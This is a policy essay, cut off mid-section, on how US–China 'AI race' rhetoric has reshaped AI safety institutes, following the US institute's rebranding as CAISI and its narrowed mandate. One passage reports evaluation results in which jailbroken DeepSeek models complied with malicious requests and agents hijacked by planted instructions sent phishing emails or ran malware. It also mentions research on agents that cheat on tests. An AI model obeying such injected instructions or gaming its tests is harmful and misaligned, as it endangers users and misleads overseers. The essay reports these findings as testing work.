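# How race rhetoric changes domestic safety institutions and international competition

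## What is race rhetoric, and which institutions does it act on?

Race rhetoric is public language that presents a technology as a contest a country must win against a named rival, whether or not such a contest exists. American politicians used it about missiles and space flight in the Cold War. Since about 2017 American officials and technology companies have used it about artificial intelligence, usually with China as the rival. From 2023 several governments set up public bodies to test the most advanced AI models and study the harm they could do. Anyone who believes in the race has a reason to want those bodies kept small or given other work, so rhetoric about a foreign rival can change domestic safety institutions.

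Some of President Donald Trump's remarks are clear examples of race rhetoric. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and "we are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so". Together, the two remarks contain a contest, a rival and a need to win. A statement that lacks any of these is not race rhetoric, so a minister who promises that AI will raise productivity is only promising growth. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the February 2025 press release that gave Britain's institute its new name, cites growth, crime and national security but names no rival country, so it is not race rhetoric by this definition.

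Other writers use a broader definition. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri describes an "arms race frame", which treats AI mainly as a contest for technological supremacy and as a matter of protection against foreign threats. The British press release, or parts of it, could probably count under that definition. The advantage of the narrower definition is that two readers of the same speech should agree on whether it qualifies.

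### Talking about a race and running one

Researchers have distinguished race rhetoric from an actual race since at least 2018, when Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* weighed the risks of both "the AI race narrative" and "an actual competitive race". In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) offer a usable test for whether a country or company is actually racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A country or company is racing if its main motive in developing AI is to speed up its own work and reach AGI before anyone else. Outsiders who apply this test have to guess at that motive.

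The Soviet atomic bomb project shows how badly people can misjudge a race if they rely on public statements. On 25 January 1946 Stalin met Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the project. Kurchatov (1946) recorded Stalin's instructions in *Notes on the discussion*: no small-scale work, no search for cheap methods, speed before polish, and the "broadest, utmost assistance" from the state. Eight months later Stalin answered written questions from a Sunday Times correspondent, and Durbrow, the American chargé d'affaires in Moscow, cabled a translation to Washington. Stalin said that atom bombs were "designed to frighten the weak-nerved" and could not decide a war. Strictly speaking, the Soviet Union was trying to catch up, since the United States had used two bombs in 1945, but readers of the Soviet press that September would not have learned how large the effort was.

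Race rhetoric can misdescribe the race. On 1 December 1958, the American trade magazine Aviation Week reported flight tests of what appeared to be a Soviet nuclear-powered bomber. An angry editorial, which Time quoted, complained that the Soviets had once again "beaten us needlessly". President Eisenhower told a press conference on 10 December that there was "no reliable evidence of any kind" of such a flight, according to Ingenium, the body that runs Canada's national science museums. The story was a hoax, and by the magazine's own account in its retrospective *1958*, it helped to extend funding for American nuclear-aircraft research by a few years. The Soviet Union did have a research programme, and in the early 1960s it flew a modified Tupolev bomber with a reactor on board, but it did not have the lead that the editorial claimed.

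People can also sincerely believe in a race without talking about it in public. Most of the scientists who pressed for the American atomic bomb feared that Germany was building one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) recounts that Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942, so for three years the Manhattan Project raced against a German crash programme that did not exist. The belief was mistaken, but it was held inside a secret project and put no pressure on anyone through public speech.

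Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) goes further, arguing that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the existing race to AGI is mostly between companies headquartered in the United States. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* adds that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, never mentions AGI.

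That last fact deserves less weight than it usually gets, because a government hiding a crash programme would also leave it out of its published plan, as Stalin did. Transformer offers better evidence that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralize computing power. A state-led push for AGI would need to do this, and data centres are harder to hide than a plan. Against this, China's State Council announced in 2017 that the country should become a world leader in AI by 2030, and the heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI. The sceptics are also not all independent of one another, since Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the 2018 paper and the research behind the Transformer article. The two countries are plainly competing, but this evidence does not establish that the two states are racing to build AGI.

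The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a Cambridge collection of essays, argues that the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling. Officials who think they are in a race act accordingly, and their counterparts abroad notice.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, identify two priorities for anyone who accepts the case for it. The first is to slow the competitor down, for which the United States has used export controls on advanced chips. The second is to avoid slowing yourself down through rules or voluntary restraint, which conflicts directly with the work of domestic oversight bodies.

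### What a safety institute does

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to block a release. The UK government says its institute's job is to build scientific evidence for policymakers. The subjects it lists include the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and commit fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute works on these with the Home Office, the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

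Much of the work is pre-release evaluation, in which an outside body tests a model before its developer makes it available. The developer generally gives the institute's staff access to the unreleased model, sometimes with some of its safeguards switched off. The staff set it tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network or answering questions that someone trying to make a weapon would get stuck on. They also try to get the model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Then they send their findings to the developer, who decides whether to fix something, wait, or release the model anyway.

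Unlike a regulator, an AI safety institute can advise but not make binding decisions. In the United States, a company cannot legally sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. The company has to show that the medicine should be approved, and the agency can inspect the factory. When Britain and the United States founded their institutes, neither passed a law requiring AI developers to hand over models for testing. The European Union is the main exception. Its AI Act empowers the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, to demand documents and access to general-purpose models, and to fine companies that refuse.

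The other institutions rely on voluntary access partly because it is faster to arrange. A minister can set up a testing team in months, while a statute takes years and has to overcome opposition. The models also sit on the companies' own servers, so without a law, testers need the companies' permission. Companies benefit from cooperating because government testers can draw on classified knowledge about weapons that a private firm would struggle to obtain.

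A developer that dislikes an institute's results can offer it less time with the next model, or none, so the institute has to stay on good terms with the firms it examines. A government can also easily change an institute's mandate, the set of tasks and limits that a law, order or minister sets for a public body. Rewriting a regulator's mandate generally takes a vote in the legislature, but a mandate that rests on a minister's announcement can be replaced by another announcement. Safety institutes are therefore far more exposed to shifts in political language than traditional regulators are, though they also have less formal power to lose.

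### Safety and security

Safety, in the broad sense common in AI policy, covers harm from any cause, including a system's own failures. Security covers harm from hostile people or states. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference with two cases. If an attacker takes over a self-driving vehicle and it crashes, the harm falls under both safety and security. If a language model gives a user wrong medical advice because of limits in its training data, and the user relies on it, the harm falls only under safety because no hostile actor caused it.

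Lin and colleagues would use "safety" only for unintended harm, and would call the hijacked vehicle a security breach that causes a safety failure. They acknowledge that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 uses the broader sense. The word "security" causes more serious confusion. Engineers mostly use "AI security" to mean protecting the AI system, such as by stopping thieves from copying a model or saboteurs from corrupting its training data. Ministers tend to mean protecting the public from people who misuse AI, as nearly everything on the British list above does. A fraudster who uses a chatbot is a security problem for the Home Office, even if nobody has attacked the chatbot.

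Loss of control is the highest-stakes case. A highly capable model that pursued goals nobody intended could do enormous damage without any hostile person or state behind it. Under a strict definition, that is a safety risk and not a security risk, so a body told to work only on security might drop it, or might keep it by broadening what counts as security.

Translation from Chinese makes comparing countries even harder. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, points out that Chinese technical writing has long translated both "safety" and "security" as *anquan*. An English reader who sees "AI safety" in a translated Chinese document can't tell from the term alone which the writer meant.

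### Six things that can change

A government can try to change an oversight body's behavior in several ways, but it rarely uses all of them. Six are worth tracking separately.

| Measure | What counts as a change | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Name | A new title, or a new key word in the old one | Press releases, the body's website |
| Mandate | Tasks or risks that someone adds or strikes out | Founding orders, ministers' statements, agreements with companies |
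| Money and staff | A larger or smaller budget; technical staff hired or gone | Budget documents, headcounts |
| Place in government | A new parent department, or a new official to report to | Organisation charts, appointments |
| Power to compel | A gain or loss in the right to demand access or documents, or to delay a release | Statutes, binding orders |
| Freedom to publish | A minister or company gains or loses a say over what comes out | Published reports, set against the tests known to have taken place |

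Some of these are much easier to observe than others. Anyone can see a new name, but a report that an official has quietly shelved leaves almost no trace, and a drop in the number of reports may only mean that companies are offering fewer models to test. Place in government may matter because a department that also has to promote an industry (a dual mandate) may handle bad news about that industry differently from one that doesn't.

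A hypothetical country has an Office for AI Safety with 120 staff. The office tests a dozen models a year for risks ranging from weapons knowledge to bad medical advice, and publishes every report online. A new minister, who has just given a speech about beating neighbouring countries, renames it the Office for AI Leadership. The office keeps its staff and budget, runs the same tests and still publishes its reports online.

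In the reverse case, the minister keeps the name but moves the office from the science ministry to the export agency, cuts it to 30 people, removes every task except hacking and weapons, and lets the companies veto publication. These decisions change the office on four measures, while the renaming, which newspapers would probably cover, changed it on one. The office's power to compel is unchanged only because it never had any.

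An institute's name still affects who applies for a job there, what foreign partners expect from it, and how easily the next minister can argue that an awkward piece of research was never its business. But the name is poor evidence about the other five measures, which matters because the American and British institutes have both changed their names since they were founded.

On 1 November 2023, as ministers and company heads met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in a speech in London. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement and standards agency inside the Department of Commerce. The British government announced its own AI Safety Institute the next day. Neither institute had its own statute. Zhao summarises the British institute's mission as evaluating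 risks from frontier models, the most advanced models at the time.

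## How does a rival's progress become an argument against oversight at home?

Fifteen months after the Bletchley Park summit, Vice President JD Vance spoke at a successor summit in Paris. He told the audience that he was "not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He had come to talk about AI opportunity. Other American politicians and companies have gone further and used the progress of a foreign rival as a reason to drop particular safeguards. They rarely set the argument out in full, but it goes roughly like this:

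1. A rival country is close behind in AI.
2. The country that gets ahead will gain an advantage that lasts.
3. That advantage would be very dangerous in the rival's hands.
4. A particular safeguard at home slows domestic developers enough to change who wins.
5. The rival will not bind itself in the same way.
6. So the safeguard must go, at least until the race is over.

The claim that a safeguard slows developers needs separate evidence for each safeguard. A licensing law that kept a new model off the market for a year would slow its developer a great deal. A safety institute that tests an unreleased model for a few weeks and can't block its release slows the developer much less, and perhaps not at all if the company is still finishing the product.

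Claims about a rival's progress can be used equally well against any safeguard. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, has found that industry and national security figures use them against antitrust and privacy rules. In October 2025 OpenAI cited China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 as a reason for America to generate more electricity. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," the policy researcher Samm Sacks told Transformer. That is an exaggeration, since Congress did not enact the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that its supporters defended on the same grounds.

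### How a threat makes an exception acceptable

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account of this kind of argument in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They call it securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable. A speaker, usually someone with standing such as a minister or a general, declares that a threat will destroy something people value, such as the state or a way of life, unless somebody acts now. The speaker then asks for a measure that the normal rules would forbid or delay, such as censorship or conscription.

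An audience then has to accept the claim. If it refuses, the speaker has made only what Buzan and his co-authors call a "securitizing move", and the issue stays in ordinary politics, where people bargain over it and weigh it against other priorities. If the audience accepts, the bargaining largely stops. Buzan and his co-authors do not ask whether the threat is real, so a tank army on the border can go through the same steps as an imaginary nuclear-powered bomber.

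AI fits this account, except that securitization usually gives the state more power over its citizens, while here the speaker asks the state to use less of its power over companies. Whom the speaker has to persuade also depends on the safeguard. Anyone who wants to override state laws with a federal statute has to persuade Congress, which is difficult. For a safety institute without its own statute, the only person to persuade is the minister in charge of it, who may well be the one making the speech.

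### What officials and companies said in 2025 and 2026

Vance's speech of 11 February 2025 made many of the points in the argument but did not connect them. He first opposed regulation on economic grounds, saying that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", that restrictions would unfairly help established companies, and that European privacy law burdened small firms with legal costs. In a separate passage, reproduced in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he accused "hostile foreign adversaries" of using AI to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech, and promised to block authoritarian regimes that stole AI for military use. He did not name China in that passage, but most of the audience must have understood that he meant it.

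Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). Near the end of his remarks, he added that concerns about safety did not all "go out the window", but that "focus matters" and the focus now had to be on opportunity (RedState, *Lightning in a Bottle*, 2025). He gave safety lower priority without saying which safeguards he would remove.

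A month later, on 13 March, OpenAI (2025) responded to the White House's public request for ideas for an AI Action Plan with a letter and proposals. OpenAI described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and an American lead that "is not wide and is narrowing". As evidence, it cited R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January. It also listed the AI laws that American states were trying to pass among China's strategic advantages. OpenAI wrote that these laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, so they could weaken the American economy and national security.

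OpenAI asked for relief from the 781 AI-related bills it counted in state legislatures that year. In return, companies would cooperate with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The only state measure it named in the request was California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models, which the governor had vetoed in September 2024.

OpenAI suggested "reimagining" the US AI Safety Institute rather than closing it, perhaps as a single "front door" to the federal government. Companies would get classified intelligence about threats, help with testing, an easier path to government contracts and protection from state laws on the security of frontier models. The office would also compare American AI with that of adversaries and check foreign models for back doors. Such an office could easily end up larger than the old institute. It would also be much more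 beholden to the companies it tests, and part of its job would be to help them beat foreign rivals.

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) carries the same date and makes a milder case. Google wrote that the world was in an AI competition whose outcome "policy decisions will determine", and that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". Like OpenAI, it asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. But it also objected to the Biden administration's AI export rules, because it thought they placed an unfair burden on American cloud companies and might harm competitiveness. Google may have been right about those rules, but it invoked the race against state laws and then opposed a measure to slow the rival, which gives readers some reason to suspect that it cares at least as much about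 cost as about the race.

Politicians made the connection more directly. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race" in May 2025, said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes him and Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell, who told the same hearing that "we want to win against China". The White House reused the hearing's title for its 23 July 2025 plan, "Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan" (House Science Committee, 2026).

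By autumn 2026 the US government had a website about the race, si.gov. The front page of the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says that America is in a race for "Super Intelligence" and that "We intend to win it." It also says that whoever builds the largest "SI ecosystem" will set global standards and collect the economic and security rewards. The White House applies the term to school competitions and data-centre permits as well as research, so it evidently means much more by it than superintelligence in the usual sense. The page names no rival, so on a strict definition it is incomplete race rhetoric, although readers can presumably infer which country is meant.

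Writers disagree about how far Chinese leaders use the same argument. Abiri sees a comparable pattern in Beijing, citing President Xi Jinping's 2018 order to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies and the July 2023 decision to drop a blanket licensing requirement from the draft rules on generative AI. He admits that the evidence is circumstantial, since the Chinese government does not hold open hearings. The final rules also kept security assessments and strict content controls. The critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* thinks the stronger versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West. Both accounts could be right, since a government can want to lead in AI and loosen one rule without believing that the first country to build AGI takes everything.

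### The Regulation Sacrifice

Abiri calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice", and sums up its logic as "win first, tidy up later". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* he accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race and asks whether the sacrifice would work. He argues that it rests on three assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a durable lead, that regulation slows innovation enough to matter, and that winning without safeguards makes a country safer on balance. He rejects all three, but his evidence varies widely in quality.

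Abiri's best-supported argument is the one against a durable lead. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, the top American model's advantage over the top Chinese model shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Chinese developers also nearly closed the gap on two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics over roughly the same period. They did so even though American companies had far more computing power and the United States attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the convergence to the falling cost of computing, the open release of many models, researchers changing jobs, and Chinese engineers learning to do more with fewer chips. Gaps on a test also shrink when everyone approaches full marks, so these figures probably overstate how fast China caught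 up.

OpenAI concludes from this narrowing lead that America must avoid anything that slows it down, while Abiri concludes that a lead of only months is not worth the loss of safeguards. Their underlying disagreement is about what a country could do with those months. Abiri concedes that giving up safeguards might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits.

Most of Abiri's evidence on the cost of regulation comes from other industries. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox", in which firms test new products under supervision, and it cut the time to authorise a product by 40%. Firms that completed the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, though the regulator chose which firms to admit, and stronger firms might have raised more money anyway. Abiri also credits California's emissions rules with helping to create Tesla. In a survey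 about digital assets, 57% of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main driver of growth, and he presents this as early evidence about AI.

Two of Abiri's examples also support the argument that oversight slows developers. The American drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 law to about 9.9 months, which shows that a well-funded regulator can speed up. But a ten-month review would be an enormous delay in an industry where, by his own account, leads last for months. He also reports that Chinese regulators held back ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, for about six months while they completed a security assessment. This undermines the claim that China won't bind its own companies, but it also shows that a safeguard can considerably delay a developer. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules can be very burdensome, and his evidence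 suggests that the burden depends on the rule. Little of that evidence concerns the pre-release testing that safety institutes do.

To judge whether speed without safeguards makes a country safer, Abiri sorts the dangers by when they are likely to arrive, following a scheme that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the Senate in 2023. Abiri expects cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation in the near term, then AI systems that help small groups make biological weapons, and in the long term AGI that nobody can control. The short American lead matters here too, because if rivals and criminals can obtain a new capability a few months after an American company builds it, rushing to build it without safeguards mostly makes the danger arrive sooner. This part of his case is about probable consequences, and it depends on how much sooner the capability arrives than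 it would have anyway.

### If the less careful side wins

A serious argument for the race view is that a country's own safeguards may not protect it from a rival's AI. If a careful country slows down and a careless rival overtakes it, the rival's system could cause a pandemic or escape human control, and the careful country would suffer with everyone else. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote in January 2025 that President Biden's executive order on AI had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that a pause in American AI development would only hand power "to adversaries who do not share our values". OpenAI gave a reason to think the rival is careless when it claimed that DeepSeek's models were more willing to explain how to commit crimes such as identity fraud.

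Whether a safeguard reduces the overall risk depends partly on how much it slows developers, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of building an extremely powerful system before China does. An American system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without a certain safeguard and a 5% chance with it, while a Chinese system has a 20% chance of causing one. The overall risk is then 12% without the safeguard and 8% with it, if the safeguard causes no delay. If the safeguard slows American developers enough to cut their chance of winning to 60%, the overall risk is 11%, so the safeguard is still worth having. It increases the overall risk only if their chance of winning falls below about 53%.

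A weaker safeguard makes the race argument much stronger. If the safeguard cuts the risk only from 10% to 9%, a fall in the chance of winning from 80% to 70% is enough to make the world more dangerous. The argument also gets stronger if a Chinese victory would itself be a catastrophe, however well Chinese engineers had built the system. On that assumption, even the safeguard that halves the risk does more harm than good if it lowers America's chance of winning below about 76%. A speaker who persuades an audience that the rival's victory threatens national survival therefore makes almost any delay look too dangerous, without showing that the safeguard causes one.

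The argument also applies only to harms that cross borders. If an American chatbot gives a patient in Ohio dangerous medical advice, an American safeguard can protect that patient whatever China does. And while the United States is ahead, American safeguards cover the world's most capable models, which are the most likely to do something new and harmful.

People can accept nearly every premise about the rival and still want oversight. Amodei warned Congress against a pause, but in the same testimony he asked for a regime of testing and auditing for powerful models. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reprints part of a news column whose writers had spoken privately with Biden's senior officials and reported that these officials calculated every move to keep China from winning at AI. The same administration set up the US AI Safety Institute, so it presumably did not think that testing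 models would make America lose the race.

### Does the rhetoric change minds?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing. People who think they are in a race have less patience for the slow, inclusive discussion needed to govern a new technology, and the talk may start the race it describes. Rendall and colleagues share this last worry about China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that Ó hÉigeartaigh, returning to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* in 2025, found that China's 2023 rules were "quite heavy-handed" and that analysts inside China feared they would slow Chinese companies more than Western ones. Americans who describe China as an unregulated rival leave this out. The critic in *The three main doctrines* complains that Westerners use the race story to justify "progress at all costs", including policies that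 favour AI companies over the rest of society.

These accounts of what the rhetoric does are plausible, but none measures its effect on an audience. Polls give some idea of what the American public believes. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) finds that three times as many Americans say China is ahead in AI as say the United States is, although many are unsure. In the same survey, 43% called American leadership in AI extremely or very important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that public opinion broadly matches the White House's view of a competitive race.

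The public mostly rejects the argument that a rival's progress is a reason for less oversight at home. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter rules on AI even if that meant giving up the lead to China, and more Republicans favoured regulation on those terms than opposed it. Swartz gives no exact percentages. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a similar result from a poll commissioned by a coalition of artists and creative organisations that campaigns on AI. A poll that mentions China to every respondent can't show how the mention affected their answers, since support for stricter rules might have been even higher without it.

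Researchers could test whether talk of a race changes support for a particular safeguard by randomly assigning people to read a message with or without it, then asking both groups whether they support the safeguard. The closest published experiment is in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 report by GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance. GovAI randomly assigned Americans to read one of three short news articles or none. One article urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China, another warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and the third added an appeal to common humanity to the same warning. GovAI then asked whether respondents agreed that America should invest more in military AI, and whether it should cooperate with China, for instance on common safety standards.

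In GovAI's survey experiment, the nationalist article and the appeal to common humanity had little effect on respondents' answers, while the plain warning about war cut agreement with more military spending by 27%. These results don't show that race rhetoric is ineffective, because there was no comparison group that hadn't just heard about a race. GovAI told every respondent, including those who read no article, that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The survey also didn't ask about regulation at home.

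*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures preferences about regulation through a conjoint experiment in seven countries. Researchers showed people invented policies whose features varied at random, then used their choices to infer which features mattered to them. On average, people in every country preferred safety to innovation. The experiment also compared government with private authority and international with national rules, but none of these comparisons tests how a foreign rival affects people's preferences.

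In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff tested race framing on elected politicians by sending one of six emails, chosen at random, to each of about 7,300 American state legislators (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Some emails told a story, such as one about growing competition with China or the wrongful arrest of a man whom facial recognition had misidentified. Others offered expert information, and a control email only introduced the organisation that sent it. The stories raised engagement, measured as clicking on the material or signing up for a webinar, by 30% over the control email. Legislators responded just as much to social and ethical themes as to economic and geopolitical ones.

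A click shows that a legislator was interested, but not that they would vote to weaken a safeguard. No published experiment appears to test whether race framing lowers support for regulating AI among voters or officials, so the size and direction of any effect are unmeasured.

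## What has happened to the US AI Safety Institute?

On 30 October 2023, two days before Vice President Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe and trustworthy development of AI. The order created much of the institute's early work by requiring its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to write guidelines for testing powerful models. Biden also used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to make developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety test results to the Commerce Department. The institute could not demand anything from companies, but the Commerce Department, which oversaw it, could. This probably helped when the institute's staff asked for voluntary access.

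President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Of the six measures (name, mandate, money and staff, place in government, power to compel, and freedom to publish), the revocation most directly changed the power to compel, because developers no longer had to file those reports. The institute survived because it was part of NIST and the Commerce Secretary could keep it there.

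Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reports that the institute had no part in the February 2025 Paris summit, where Vice President Vance spoke, and that it narrowly escaped major cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office. Axios expected the new name to keep the word "safety", but five days later, on 3 June according to MeriTalk, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Either the name changed at the last minute or Axios had seen an old draft.

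Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* quotes Lutnick as complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He then promised that the centre would keep commercial AI "secure to our national security standards". National security therefore remained his main reason for oversight, although he had just objected to its use as a pretext.

### The old mandate and the new one

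NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's current tasks under the name it took in autumn 2026. "SI", for "Super Intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. The task of opposing foreign regulation, which Nextgov quoted in June 2025, is still listed word for word. The institute's earlier aims come from its founding announcement, its later work under Biden, and the plans its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, described in March 2024.

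| Subject | US AI Safety Institute, 2023 to 2025 | US centre, since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Reduce the risks of AI models through testing, guidance and standards | Be industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research |
| Risks | Emerging risks and known harms, without a fixed list | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
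| AI-generated content | Standards for telling synthetic material from real, including watermarks | No mention |
| American models | Voluntary testing agreements with developers | Voluntary testing agreements; leads "unclassified" evaluations |
| Foreign models | No separate task | Compare them with American models, track their adoption, look for back doors and foreign influence |
| National security agencies | A joint testing task force from November 2024 | Joint evaluations and test methods with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
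| International standards | Cooperation with allied governments | "U.S. dominance" of the standards |
| Foreign regulation | A level playing field for companies that operate across borders | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |

Two features of the institute hardly changed. It was already testing models with the defence and energy departments under Biden, and its agreements with companies were voluntary from the start. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie described the renaming as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". That description fits the testing but not the rest of the mandate.

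The biggest loss is in the range of risks the institute covers. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice does demonstrable harm, but it has little in common with the three examples on the list, so a director who wanted to work on it would have to rely on the words "such as". In 2025 a sceptical official could also have excluded loss of control over an AI system on the grounds that no one had demonstrated it.

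The foreign regulation task means that the centre must both test American models and defend them abroad. If it found a serious flaw in an American model and a European regulator cited the finding to justify a stricter rule, the centre would have to argue against a rule based on its own evidence, or at least keep quiet. NIST's list of the centre's news and publications includes no lobbying of this kind, so the task may matter less in practice than on paper.

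The new mandate also closely resembles OpenAI's March 2025 proposal for a "front door" to the federal government, and both include a search for back doors in foreign models. The mandate omits the protection from state laws that OpenAI wanted, which a Commerce Secretary could not have granted. The resemblance does not prove that Lutnick copied the proposal, since other companies and officials were asking for similar things, but the centre's mandate did become much closer to what OpenAI, one of the companies it tests, had requested.

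### What the centre went on testing

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the institute evaluate their major models, and the testing continued after the renaming. The centre later added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. By mid-2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations. NIST's list names only a handful of the models, so most of this work was not public even before the White House restricted publication.

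The best-known public evaluation is the centre's report of 30 September 2025 on models from DeepSeek, the maker of R1. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so the centre did not need the company's permission. The centre compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. The gap in ability was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

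The security tests produced much larger gaps. In one, the staff used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request that tricks a model into dropping its safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In another, the staff planted hostile instructions in material that an AI agent would read during an ordinary task. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow those instructions, and in the simulation some of them sent phishing emails or ran malware. The centre also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models.

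The jailbreak and hijacking results are useful to anyone deciding whether to build a product on DeepSeek, and the old institute could have run the same tests. The comparison of political narratives fits the new mandate's focus on foreign influence. In April 2026 the centre evaluated a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and published the results on 1 May.

NIST's list also includes a good deal of work that is less political. The centre wrote about the statistics of model evaluations and the difficulty of monitoring AI systems after release, agreed to help a federal procurement agency evaluate models, and published research on AI agents that cheat on tests. Technical research on AI risk has therefore continued at the centre since the Trump administration renamed it.

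In May 2026, NIST also dropped "Safety" from the name of the consortium of outside organisations that helped with its AI work. The National (2026) reports that the renamed Artificial Intelligence Consortium would focus on "AI innovation and adoption", and that NIST tied the change to President Trump's AI Action Plan. The consortium's six task groups would still work on measuring and evaluating AI.

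### A director for four days

By then the centre was having trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). No reason was public at the time.

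According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became the centre's acting head. He already had a large agency to run. The centre still had strong technical staff, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models. The "head of AI safety" title remained in use after the institute was renamed.

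Burns's removal shows how little protection the centre had. A president can replace the heads of many American agencies, but it is unusual for a technical office inside a standards agency to lose its director to White House politics within a week. Burns had previously worked at Anthropic, one of the companies that the centre tests, so a concern about a conflict of interest would have been reasonable. Hostility towards Anthropic is a different motive, and it would give other researchers who have worked at an unpopular company a reason not to apply.

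### The NSA gets the classified tests

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up a new way of testing frontier models and gave the centre no role by name. In its opening lines, Trump credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Most of the order is about defending computer networks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order treats AI as "both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector".

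The testing scheme has several steps:

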